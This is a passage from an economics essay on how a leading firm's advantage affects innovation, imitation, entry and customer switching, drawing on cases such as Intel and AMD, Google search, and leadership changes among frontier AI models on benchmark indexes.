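Kassab and Xie then had 94 people play 470 such races. Those who started ahead won about 95% of the time. On the scale from 0 to 2, players' effort averaged about 1.7 when level, 1.5 when ahead and 0.9 when behind. The theory predicts this order, but most followers didn't quit at once, and leaders eased off less than they could have. Some of the followers' effort came in rounds with a one-point gap, where the theory allows for it. An earlier experiment by Zizzo (2002), which Kassab and Xie also describe, fitted the theory worse. Its leaders invested no more than its followers, and investment didn't change with the gap as predicted.

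Tournaments raise the same problem. A much weaker contestant has little chance of winning however hard she tries, so neither she nor her opponent has much reason to try hard. In *Competition, Shifting Leadership, and Industry Progress*, Denrell and Fang cite Brown (2011), a study of golfers who faced Tiger Woods, as part of the evidence that contestants try harder when they are evenly matched. Other researchers have disputed Brown's result, so it adds only a little support.

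### Too much copying from one firm

Denrell and Fang's own model does not include discouragement. Every firm always wants to improve, but a single superior firm can still hold back the industry.

In Denrell and Fang's simulation, each of a hundred firms makes a hundred choices, each with ten options, only one of them right. A firm that chooses at random gets about ten right, and the best of the hundred firms gets about 18. In every period, each firm finds the best performer and copies each of its choices with a probability of 5%. Denrell and Fang then varied how many choices one particular firm had right at the start.

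Raising the leading firm's starting score from 20 to about 35 lowered the average score that the industry eventually reached, even though the other firms had a better firm to copy. The average recovered only when the leading firm started with a score of about 50, five times that of an ordinary firm.

Firms also copy the leader's mistakes. A leader that gets 30 of 100 choices right gets 70 wrong. A mediocre firm may be one of the few with the right answer to one of those 70, and it is likely to replace that answer with the leader's wrong one. The firm still gains on balance, because the leader is right more often than it is, but the industry may lose the right answer for good. If several firms take turns at the top, the others copy from all of them, and rare good ideas have more time to spread.

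Giving the leader one close competitor was enough to undo the harm. With one firm starting at 30 and another at 28, the industry ended up as well off as when the best firm started at 20. Faster copying also removed the problem, because the other firms caught up before they had all spent a long time imitating the same firm.

The firms in the simulation never experiment, and they keep a copied practice even if it makes them worse. Real firms do experiment, so they could rediscover a good idea that everyone had dropped, and the loss would probably be smaller. If the lead is so large that the leader starts with every choice right, the others lose nothing by copying it. The model adds a reason to want a strong second firm, even in an industry where no firm is discouraged.

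### What the leader still has to gain

A patent race ends when one firm wins, so a leader that is sure to win can slow down. In most markets, though, a firm can keep earning more by improving. In the earlier example, customers buy 100 − P units at a price of P, and the rival's cost is 60. The table shows how much extra profit the leader makes from each cut in its cost.

| Cut in the leader's unit cost | Extra profit with a rival at 60 | Extra profit with no rival |
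|---|---|---|
| From 60 to 40 | 800 | 500 |
| From 40 to 20 | 800 | 700 |
| From 20 to 0 | 900 | 900 |

A firm with no rival gains less from the first cost cut because the new profit replaces the 400 it was already earning. Gilbert calls this the replacement effect, and it was central to Arrow's argument that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a competitive firm. In this example, having a rival adds 300 to the reward for the first cut, 100 for the second and nothing for the third, when the lead is already drastic.

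The reward itself doesn't shrink as the lead grows, though. A leader far ahead still saves money on every unit it sells, and a drastic leader also sells more units when it cuts its price. But it loses the extra push from the rival. The table leaves out the cost of the research, which may rise once the easy savings are gone. It also keeps the rival's cost at 60, whereas a rival that was catching up would give the leader a reason to hurry.

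Managers may not pursue every gain the owners want. The economist John Hicks thought that the best of all monopoly profits was a quiet life. Suppose that lazy management adds 5 to a firm's unit cost, and that its rival's cost is 60. If the firm's cost was also 60 before the increase, it loses all its customers. If its cost was 40, it still charges 60, and its profit falls from 800 to 600. If its cost was 10, it raises its price from 55 to 57.50, and its profit falls from 2,025 to about 1,806. A leader can therefore survive slack that would ruin a firm with an equal rival, and once its lead is drastic, its customers pay part of the added cost through a higher price.

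Whether managers get lazy depends on what they want. Aghion and colleagues discuss a model by Hart (1983) in which managers care mainly about keeping the firm afloat and keeping their jobs. Competition makes them cut costs because they fear bankruptcy, which a firm far ahead has little reason to fear. In later models, this effect disappears if managers care enough about money. Slack alone can't explain the British results. If it could, more competition would always have led to more innovation, but patenting fell in the most competitive industries.

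### Intel without AMD

Intel is a useful test because it led its industry for decades with one serious rival, AMD. Together they sold 95% of the processors in personal computers. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) fitted a model of the industry to data on prices, quality, sales and costs from 1993 to 2004, then removed AMD from the model.

"Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?" (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) estimates that Intel would have improved its processors 4.2% faster without AMD. Performance was doubling about every seven quarters, and at that faster rate it would have doubled in roughly 6.7 quarters. But prices would have been 50% higher and consumers $12 billion a year worse off. On these figures, AMD greatly benefited customers, but only by keeping prices down.

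Intel had to compete with its own old chips. Processors hardly wear out, and 82% of the computers people bought in 2004 replaced one they already had. To sell an upgrade, Intel had to offer something clearly better than the customer's current computer. Without AMD, it would have made more on each upgrade, and so would have had more reason to improve its chips. Bakers don't compete with their past sales in this way, because customers eat the bread and need more.

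Goettler and Gordon's other simulations support this explanation. If enough first-time buyers had been arriving, Intel would have innovated less as a monopolist. When they ignored that customers keep their old processors, the effect of competition on innovation reversed. The result also depends on how easily the laggard can learn from the leader. With no learning, the laggard falls so far behind that it gives up, and a monopolist innovates faster than two competitors do. With a moderate amount, two competitors innovate faster. With a lot, the leader gains too little from staying in front, and a monopolist is again faster.

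In a simulation of the microprocessor industry, innovation was fastest when AMD was shut out of half the market, and consumers did best when it was shut out of 40%. This suggests that restricting a rival's sales could sometimes benefit customers, because the faster progress outweighs the higher prices. But the simulation covers only one industry, in which the two firms licensed each other's technology and AMD caught up with Intel in about 2000. It doesn't show what Intel would have done with a rival that was still selling chips but had fallen hopelessly behind.

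How much a leader invests also depends on the source of its lead. A leader that is better at research gets more for each dollar it spends, so it may well invest more than its rivals and stay ahead. In a model of successive product generations, such a leader's investment rises with its advantage up to a point and then falls. In the same model, a leader that relies on its reputation invests less than its followers.

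A wide gap can also change the kind of improvement firms look for. *Standing on the Shoulders of Midgets* (Cabral, 2016) models a dominant firm and a small one. The dominant firm earns more from the same technology, for instance because of its brand. Its advantage is its market position, so the small firm may well have the better product. Either firm can look for incremental improvements, which decide who has the better technology, or for a radical one, which makes its inventor the dominant firm.

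As dominance grows, radical innovation increases because there is more to win by becoming the dominant firm. Incremental innovation falls, partly because the small firm expects to gain less from a slightly better product when its rival is dominant. The dominant firm works hard whenever its technology falls behind, so it soon regains the lead and then has little to gain from another small improvement. Cabral proves these results only for firms that put very little weight on the future, but numerical examples with more patient firms show the same pattern.

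The results change if the dominant firm can buy the small firm's technology, as Google did with Android and YouTube. The small firm can then get part of what its invention is worth to the dominant firm, so greater dominance increases both incremental and radical innovation. But the option to sell also makes the small firm's position better, which weakens its incentive to replace the dominant firm. For a given degree of dominance, buyouts therefore lead to more incremental improvements and fewer radical ones.

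## What makes a lead grow, last or close

How a gap develops depends on more than effort. The gap between two bakers who work equally hard can still widen if the one who is ahead gets more out of each hour. A baker can also build a lead over years and lose it in a week because her apprentice leaves with the recipe.

### What widens a lead

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), Sherwin Rosen explained how a small difference in quality can produce a huge difference in income. This happens in winner-take-all markets, where customers see lower quality as a poor substitute and the best seller can serve many more people at little extra cost. The best baker in a town can't supply the whole town because she can bake only so many loaves. If she wrote the best recipe book, she could sell a copy to everyone in the county, and the second-best book might hardly sell at all.

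Alan Krueger found in *The Economics of Real Superstars* (2005) that the top 1% of performers took 26% of American concert revenue in 1982 and 56% in 2003. Rosen's mechanism may explain only part of this increase, since Krueger thought falling record sales had also led artists to charge more for concerts. Winner-take-all demand mainly increases the leader's income, and the leader's capability lead grows only if it can use that money to improve faster than its rivals.

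Network effects make a product more valuable as more people use it. People bought computers that ran Windows because developers wrote programs for it, and developers wrote those programs because Windows had the most buyers. In the American antitrust case against Microsoft, the trial judge found in 1999 that Windows had about 70,000 programs. IBM's competing system, OS/2 Warp, had about 2,500 at its peak and never exceeded roughly 10% of the market. Even an operating system as good as Windows could have had much less to offer buyers because fewer programs ran on it.

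Scale helps when a large cost, such as training an AI model, doesn't depend on the number of customers. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, cites estimates of $60 million to $100 million for GPT-4 and about $500 million for GPT-4.5. A $500 million cost works out to $5 per customer for a developer with 100 million customers and $100 for one with 5 million. A richer developer can also run more experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

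Firms also learn by producing. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) found that a firm's cost of making memory chips fell by about 20% each time its total past output doubled. If firms learned only from their own production, one that had made eight times as many chips as its rival would have about half the rival's unit cost. But firms also learned from chips that other firms made, about a third as much per chip as from their own. A leader's output therefore lowers its rivals' costs too, which slows the growth of its lead.

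A leader can also buy a rival before it catches up. In the earlier pricing example, a leader with a unit cost of 40 earned 800 next to a rival with a cost of 60, and 900 without it. The leader would pay up to 100 to buy and close this rival, which earns nothing. If the rival were about to reduce its own cost to 40, competition would reduce the leader's profit to zero, so the leader would pay up to 900. A leader with a drastic lead earns the same with or without the rival, so it has no reason to buy the rival unless it expects the rival to improve.

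*Killer Acquisitions* (2021), by Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, examines whether drug companies buy competing projects to shut them down. Buyers were less likely to continue developing an acquired drug if it overlapped with one of their own products. The researchers estimate that the buyer intended to shut the project down in 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions.

### What closes it

Copying is usually cheaper than inventing because the imitator already knows what works. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner studied 48 new products in *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981) and found that copying cost about 65% as much as the original development and took about 70% as long. AI developers can copy unusually directly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. A leader can make this harder by restricting who may use its model.

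Employees who leave take their knowledge with them, including knowledge of which approaches failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Three years later, the company's Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead.

A new technology can make a leader's experience nearly worthless. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) describes how this happened with the machines that print circuits onto chips. A different company led each of the five generations of these machines. Perkin-Elmer had more than three-quarters of the sales in one generation and about a tenth in the next. The established firms were good at improving the parts of a machine but failed to see how a new design changed the way the parts worked together.

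Such upsets don't always continue. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that one company now makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips.

### When the threat of entry is enough

A newcomer can also end a lead, sometimes without entering the market. William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig developed this idea in *Contestable Markets and the Theory of Industry Structure* (1982).

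Suppose a plane costs $10,000 a day to run on a route with 100 passengers, so an airline breaks even at a fare of $100. If the only airline on the route charges $150, a newcomer can lease a plane, charge $140, take all the passengers and make $4,000 a day. When the first airline cuts its fare, the newcomer returns the plane and leaves with its profit. To prevent this, the first airline has to charge $100 from the start, even though it has a monopoly on the route.

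Suppose the newcomer must also spend $200,000 on advertising, which it can't get back if it leaves. It would need 50 days of profit to cover this. If the first airline responds within a week, the newcomer earns at most $28,000 and loses at least $172,000 overall, so it stays away and the fare remains at $150. Even a small unrecoverable cost removes the threat of entry if the incumbent can instantly cut its price to cost.

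Baumol, Panzar and Willig also assumed that a newcomer could match the incumbent's service and costs. If the first airline could run the plane for $7,000 and everyone else needed $10,000, the threat of entry would bring the fare down only to $100, and the leader would keep $30 per passenger. Easy entry can therefore discipline a firm that is large but no better than its potential rivals, while a firm with lower costs or a better service can still profit from that advantage.

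In *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* (2008), Goolsbee and Syverson tested the effect of threatened entry by studying routes where Southwest Airlines, a low-cost carrier, had started operating at both airports but didn't yet fly between them. Southwest often added such routes soon afterwards. The established airlines cut their fares significantly before Southwest's first flight on a route, and these early cuts made up more than half of its total effect on their fares. Fares didn't fall on routes to nearby airports that Southwest didn't serve.

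This is good evidence that the threat of entry can lower prices, but the market wasn't perfectly contestable. If it had been, fares would already have been at cost before Southwest reached the second airport, and its first flight wouldn't have changed them. Customers benefited because a particular strong rival had already paid for most of what it needed to enter.

Frontier AI is much harder to enter. A failed developer can sell or rent out its chips, but it can't recover what it spent on training a model nobody wants. The most likely entrants are therefore firms that already have chips and researchers for other work, much as Southwest already had staff at both airports.

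### How often the lead changes in AI

The research organisation Epoch AI combines AI models' results on more than fifty tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen more models had taken the lead by June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these later leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

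These figures count models, and a developer's new model can overtake its own older one. By Epoch AI's published scores, OpenAI led for about seven months, from the release of o3 on 16 April 2025 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November. Four OpenAI models held the top place in turn during that time. The lead was narrow, though. When GPT-5 came out in August with a score of 150, xAI's Grok 4 was about three points behind. That gap is about two and a half months of progress, since the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

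Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error. If it required a clear difference, there would be fewer changes and longer leads.

Competition for first place remained close in the autumn of 2026. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166. By 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that the model had also taken first place on the Artificial Analysis index from another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon.

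On Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Fable 5.2 ranked only seventh. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of the ranking, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and the tenth model at 1501. On Arena's rating scale, this 26-point gap means voters would prefer the top model to the tenth about 54% of the time. In web development, Fable 5.2 ranked first, 81 points ahead of the tenth model, so voters would prefer it to that model about 61% of the time.

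Open-weight models limit how badly any closed developer can treat its customers. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months overall, so there is little sign that the gap is closing. The page gives longer lags for cybersecurity (6 to 7 months) and for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly (about 7 months). According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.

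At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap should equal a lag of almost seven months, not four. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the frontier score rises in jumps when new models come out. If it jumps from 150 to 154, a follower that later scores 151 counts as matching a level the frontier passed on the day of the jump, even though it is 3 points below the model that scored 154.

Such lags look backwards, measuring how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. A customer waiting for a better alternative needs the forward-looking figure, but it is a forecast that depends on how fast the follower will improve. The two are equal only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did.

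### Usage, developers and suppliers

Antitrust agencies often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Akimitsu puts the index at about 1,150 for usage of frontier models, equivalent to nearly nine equal firms, and at 1,410 for cloud computing. American agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

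Chip supply is far more concentrated. The memory used in AI chips scores 4,174, and advanced packaging, a late step in making the chips, scores 8,100. A newcomer to AI development can choose among several cloud providers, but they all depend on the same few manufacturers.

Usage is also less concentrated than leadership. OpenAI and Anthropic account for all six of the longest leads on Epoch AI's index. A dozen suppliers can share the market while only two or three of them set the quality of the best product. Concentration figures also leave out how fast positions change, so *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) proposes tracking entry, switching, innovation and access to important inputs as well.

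*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) examines whether the gap between AI developers is narrowing. It uses Arena ratings for 422 models from 59 organisations and compares the leader with lower-ranked models, averaging over eight categories such as coding and creative writing.

| Distance from the leader to | Change, July 2024 to September 2026 |
|---|---|
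| 10th-ranked model | −53% |
| 20th-ranked model | −61% |
| 50th-ranked model | −66% |

The number of different developers within 100 points of the leader also grew 2.4-fold, so the top ranks filled not only because leading developers each released several models. Developers' new models improved most in the categories where the developer had been furthest behind. Each extra 10 points behind went with an extra 4.8 points of improvement.

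Raman and colleagues explain this with a model in which developers invest to win more comparisons. If returns diminish, a developer that is behind in a category gains more from the same investment than one that is ahead, so the gap shrinks. Developers don't have to become identical, and some kept the same strengths and weaknesses throughout. Customers can benefit from that variety.

Usage also spread out on OpenRouter, where the effective number of developers (the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same concentration) grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Raman and colleagues warn that OpenRouter covers only part of the market and that their data can't show that leaderboards caused the convergence.

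Arena ratings can also converge even if the models' abilities do not. If two models both answer an everyday question well, voters will choose each about equally often, even if one is far better at hard problems. This could be why the top ten are further apart in web development, where voters can look at a working page. The steady lag of open-weight models on Epoch AI's index also suggests that Arena overstates the convergence. It seems safe to conclude that more developers now have models good enough for ordinary use, but it is much less certain that they are catching up on the hardest tasks.

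### Runaway leader or interchangeable models

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes how one developer could end up with the whole market. A better model attracts more users, whose conversations and corrections provide training data, which improves the model further. Zhang and Zhang simulate four developers, one of which starts with 10% more data. The outcome depends on the ratio of η, the rate at which a developer turns usage into useful data, to μ, the rate at which data go out of date. The advantage fades and the four become equal if η/μ is below about 1.5, but the leader takes the entire market if it is higher.

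They chose their baseline value, 1.2, to be below the threshold. They argue that the industry is moving towards monopoly as feedback from users becomes more important, but they don't measure η or μ in any real company.

The threshold is doubtful because the formula behind it implies that the baseline industry should already tip into monopoly, which doesn't happen in the simulation. In the formula, a model that is 1% better gets 1.875% more usage, and 1% more data adds 0.845% to the growth of its capability. Multiplying these gives a feedback strength of 1.58, against a restoring force of 0.6. The formula also includes a term for η and μ, but that term equals one when the stock of data is steady, because new data then exactly replace what goes out of date.

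The restoring force is also inconsistent. It pulls developers back together in the derivation, but in another of the simulations the same parameter makes laggards lose value faster. In that simulation, a developer that invests 50% more captures nearly the whole market within five years while its rivals don't change their behavior. Real rivals would probably respond by investing more or by copying, and Raman and colleagues found that laggards improved most where they were furthest behind.

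The argument also holds only if usage data is decisive. ChatGPT had far more users than Claude in 2024, but Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both took the lead on Epoch AI's index that year. Either the feedback from users had little effect or other things mattered more.

Grogan argues nearly the opposite, that expensive training on general text no longer gives a developer a lasting advantage. Most of the text and many of the techniques are public. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1 and reportedly cost under $6 million to train. Grogan contrasts this with a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that frontier training would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. He concludes that open models have reached parity for most tasks.

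The $6 million and the billions in the forecast cover different work. The $6 million excluded DeepSeek's earlier research and failed experiments, and R1 matched a level that OpenAI had reached months before, while the forecast was for reaching a new level. A low-cost follower shows that rivals can quickly match a leader's advances, but the leader can still stay a few months ahead.

Grogan's evidence that progress is flattening is also weak. He notes that GPT-4 raised the score on a widely used knowledge test only from about 70% to 86.4%, after larger gains in the previous generation. But the 70% is the score of GPT-3.5, an intermediate model, so the comparison doesn't cover a full generation. Scores also can't exceed 100%, and the share of wrong answers fell by more than half, from about 30% to 13.6%. On Epoch AI's index, progress sped up by 90% in April 2024, around when developers began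 to train models to reason at length before answering.

The newsletter Interconnects better explains why customers still pay for the best model. Once an open model can do a task, the price of that task collapses. By then the best closed models can do new and more valuable tasks, so models may be interchangeable for older work but still quite different for newer work.

Even if models were interchangeable, there might be few sellers. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) treats the similarity of models and the capital needed to build one as separate questions. In one of its four scenarios, models are as alike as barrels of crude oil, but only a handful of giant companies can afford to produce them. These companies would be roughly equal, so customers could play them off against each other, but newcomers would pose little threat.

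### From a lead in time to a lead in capability

Leads in AI have mostly lasted months, and imitation closes them about as fast as they open. This could change if AI starts to do much of the research. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra argues that a lead of the same length would then mean a much larger gap in capability.

If the frontier advances by 15 index points a year, a developer three months ahead of its rival leads by about 4 points (15 × 3/12). If the leader then builds an AI that speeds up its research tenfold, the rival needs three more months to build the same AI. In that time, the leader makes 30 months of progress at the old speed, or about 37 points. For comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro, released three years apart, differ by about 33 points.

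Once the rival has the same help, both advance at 150 points a year. The leader is still three months ahead, but its lead has grown from 4 points to 37. If the rival never gets the help, it needs 30 months to reach the leader's current level, and the leader will have advanced further by then.

The rival may get some help earlier, for example by renting the leader's previous model. This shortens the time it needs to reach the point where its own research speeds up tenfold. If the leader works s times as fast as before and the rival r times as fast, the gap at that point is 3.75 × s/r.

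| Leader's speed | Rival's speed before it has the same AI | Gap once it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 points |
| 2 | 1 | 8 points |
| 10 | 1 | 37 points |
| 10 | 3 | 12 points |

The calculation assumes that nothing leaks. If an employee left with the method after one month, the rival could start its own acceleration much sooner. Distillation would help the rival only if it could use the leader's new model, and a leader with a very valuable research system might keep it in-house. Cotra suggests requiring developers to sell any model they use internally, which would raise the rival's speed in the table towards the leader's.

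It also assumes that the tenfold speed-up applies to all research work and stays constant. If AI makes half of the work ten times faster, but the other half is waiting for experiments to run, research as a whole becomes only about 1.8 times faster. The three-month lead is then worth about 7 points. The speed-up could also fade as easy discoveries run out, or grow as each new model improves the next.

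Computing power may be the tightest limit on how fast a lead can grow. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or about 26% a quarter. A developer whose AI proposes ten times as many experiments can't get ten times as many chips in three months. It could choose its experiments better, run smaller ones, or stop selling access to its models and use the freed chips for research. Nobody outside the developers knows how much these steps would help.

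The record up to late 2026 shows nothing close to a tenfold speed-up. The frontier rose in a roughly straight line at 14 points a year after September 2024, even as developers gained computing power and better AI tools. Fable 5.2's score may be a sign of change. At 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, the frontier would have reached about 167 by November 2026. Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is a rise of about 19 points a year, or 1.4 times the earlier rate. But this is only one model, and Epoch AI revises its scores as it adds tests.

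Evidence on whether AI can do research work is mixed. Mantell and Stewart describe how Epoch AI tested six models on eleven tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate those jobs. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

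Public scores could also miss the start of an acceleration. They mostly cover models that developers have released, while the first speed-up would come from a model used inside one company. Rivals and customers might learn of it only when the company released a much better product or stopped releasing its best models.

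## Whether customers can leave and can judge what they get

The calculations so far assumed that customers leave as soon as another offer is better for them. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman studied what happens when they don't. When a firm is getting worse, customers can go elsewhere, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Managers notice lost sales but can't tell from them what went wrong. Customers who complain can tell them, though managers can ignore complaints.

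Customers can discipline a firm by leaving only if they have somewhere acceptable to go. The threat of leaving also makes complaints more effective. A guest with a broken shower will probably get it fixed sooner if there is another hotel across the street than if the hotel is the only one on an island. But if switching hotels takes only five minutes, guests may leave without complaining, and the hotel won't learn about the shower.

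Hirschman had seen something similar in Nigeria, where the railway served its customers badly even though lorries competed with it over long distances. The customers who would have complained loudest had already switched to lorries, and the government covered the railway's losses. So a rival can reduce the pressure on a dominant firm by taking the customers most likely to complain.

How much losing customers disciplines a leading firm depends on which customers leave. If its rivals' products are worse, the customers who care most about quality are the last to go. They stay and complain, but the firm knows how much they would dislike the alternative, so it has less reason to act on their complaints.

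*Taking Voice Seriously*, a later reply to Hirschman, argues that leaders will tend to respond when members can leave easily or can't leave at all, and less so when leaving is possible but difficult. People who are stuck have a strong reason to act together. The argument is about public goods, such as schools, where parents who can't leave can at least organise and vote. Customers of a private firm are usually strangers to each other and have no vote, so they have less reason to expect a response when they can't leave.

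A customer may stay with a bad supplier because there is no good alternative. Even if there is one, switching may take money, time or effort, or the customer may never get round to it. And some customers can't tell good service from bad, so they see no reason to leave.

### Why people stay with Google

Google handles about 90% of web searches worldwide. Users pay nothing, so Google can't exploit its lead by charging users more, but it can show them worse results or more advertisements.

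Google found in a 2020 internal study that it could make its search results significantly worse without losing much revenue, according to Judge Amit Mehta's 2024 ruling in *United States v. Google*. Mehta reasoned that this is the same kind of power as the power to raise a price without losing customers. He also found that Google raised advertising prices without considering what its rivals charged. The central issue in the case was exclusive distribution agreements (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025).

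A firm can ignore its rivals' prices and still be under pressure from them, because it will notice if its own sales fall. But *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, a set of Department of Justice slides, quotes Judge Mehta's finding that Google had profitably raised advertising prices "substantially above the competitive level". *Google Quality Issues*, published by the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, says Google didn't dispute the gradual increases but called them experiments, since it could never be sure what an advertisement was worth to the advertiser.

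The study of search quality is harder to interpret because revenue is a poor measure of user satisfaction. If the ordinary results get worse, some people may click on more advertisements, and others may search less without switching to a rival. Ryan Moulton, who has worked on Google's ranking algorithms for more than 18 years, said that people attempt fewer tasks when results are worse, according to Search Engine Roundtable. He was publicly disputing some of the courts' claims and has an obvious interest in the matter, but if he is right, Google has a reason to keep its results good even when nobody leaves for Microsoft's Bing.

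The ruling alone can't show whether users stayed because Google was better, because switching was a nuisance, or because they had never tried anything else. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations with an experiment on 2,354 American desktop users, 96% of whom did most of their searches on Google. A browser extension recorded their searches from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. One group had to choose a search engine and got help setting it up. Another was offered money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks and then had to choose a search engine. A third was offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, after which the researchers left them alone.

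When Google users were simply asked to choose a search engine, 1.2% switched to Bing. Of those offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% switched, and a third of the switchers, or about 19% of everyone offered the money, chose to keep Bing when the payment ended. The main difference between the two groups was that one had tried Bing. Among those who actively kept it, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it, so familiarity may explain some of the effect.

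In the group offered payment to change the default for two days, 81% accepted. Two months later, 46% of them were still using Bing. When asked why, 38% of those who had stayed said they preferred Bing, and 42% said they had forgotten or been too lazy to switch back.

The payments also show how much people valued Google's lead. Bing's share was 31% when people were offered $1 to use it for two weeks, and still only 74% when they were offered $25. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the median user of Google's Chrome browser would need $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, or about $83 a year at that rate. In the earlier quality formula, this is how much worse Google could serve that user before Bing became the better choice. After two weeks of using Bing, the figure fell to $2.99, a small drop that changed many people's choice because so many were close to indifferent.

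Allcott and colleagues then fitted a model to these results and used it to predict the effects of different rules. In the model, Bing starts with 11% of the two companies' combined searches.

| Change | Bing's share | Effect on users, per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Remove switching costs, inattention and mistaken beliefs about quality | +13 points | +$6 |
| Make Chrome users choose when they install the browser | +1.3 points | Small gain |
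| Make Bing the default on every browser | +39 points | −$73 |
| Make Bing the default, then ask users to choose | +15 points | About zero |

Google would therefore keep about 76% of searches even if everyone knew what Bing was like and chose freely. Most people prefer Google, although some only slightly. Very little of the 13-percentage-point loss comes from switching costs, which the researchers found to be negligible. Inattention alone also explains very little of it, although 34% of users were persistently inattentive. Mistaken beliefs matter more, and in a summary for ProMarket the researchers say that Google is better but that users overestimate by how much. Defaults help Google mainly by keeping people from trying Bing and learning that the difference is smaller than they thought.

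The earlier account of the next-best offer rests on the assumption that customers know what that offer is worth. But they act on how far ahead they believe the leader is, so a leader can profit from an advantage it no longer has. If Bing's search results became as good as Google's, for example, most Google users wouldn't notice.

To test how people respond to poor results, the researchers also had the extension reverse the order of the ordinary results on each page for some of the people who had accepted $10 to use Bing. These users rated Bing's results as less relevant, but its share fell by only about 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. This fits Google's own study, since users noticed the service was worse and mostly stayed. However, the links they wanted were still on the page, and the experiment was too small to rule out a fall of up to 9 points.

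The participants were paid survey takers who were more educated and earned more than most Americans. The experiment also covered only desktop computers, and switching may well be harder on a phone.

### When the buyer can't judge the work

People could find out what Bing was like by using it, which makes it an experience good. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) studies goods and services that buyers can't fully judge even after using them. A driver whose car runs well after an expensive repair still doesn't know whether a cheaper one would have been enough.

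The seller of a credence good can cheat in three ways. A garage can do too little, do more than the car needs, or do a small repair and charge for a large one. Competition doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose half the cars that come to a garage need a small repair, which costs the garage $20, and half need a large one, which costs $60. A working car is worth $100 to its owner, who can't tell which repair the car needs or which one the garage has done.

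A garage that doesn't fear punishment does the small repair on every car and charges for the large one. Owners expect this. A visit has an even chance of fixing the car, so it is worth $50 to them, and a garage without competitors can charge that much. If there are several equally good garages, they undercut each other until the price reaches $20. Owners are then $30 better off on average, but half the cars still don't work. An honest garage would have to charge at least $40 on average, and owners have no reason to believe it is honest, since it could take the $40 and do only the small repair.

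Two rules could help. Liability requires the garage to fix the car, and verifiability lets the owner see which repair the garage did, though not whether the car needed it.

| Rule | What garages do if they compete | Price | Owner's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Small repair on every car | $20 | $30 |
| Liability | The repair each car needs | $40 for any car | $60 |
| Verifiability | The repair each car needs | $20 or $60 | $60 |

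Liability works because a garage that has to fix every car for the same price saves money by doing no more than necessary. Verifiability works, in theory, if the garage earns the same profit on both repairs. Suppose the small repair costs the garage $20 and the large one costs it $60. If it charges $30 and $70, it makes $10 either way and has no reason to lie. If it charged $30 and $90, it would make $30 on each large repair and recommend one to everybody. Owners therefore have to look at both prices and avoid garages that profit more from one repair than the other.

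Without either rule, the market can also collapse. If nine cars in ten needed the large repair, a visit would be worth only $10 to the owner, less than the cost of even the small repair. Nobody would go, although honest repairs would leave garages and owners a combined $44 better off per car.

Dulleck and colleagues tested these predictions on 936 people who played buyers and sellers. Competition lowered prices and produced the most trade, but it didn't increase the total gain to buyers and sellers unless sellers were liable, which suggests that bad treatment offset the gains from the additional sales. Liability had a crucial effect, while verifiability had a minor one at best, even though the theory predicted that it would work as well as liability. Letting sellers build a reputation had little effect, as predicted.

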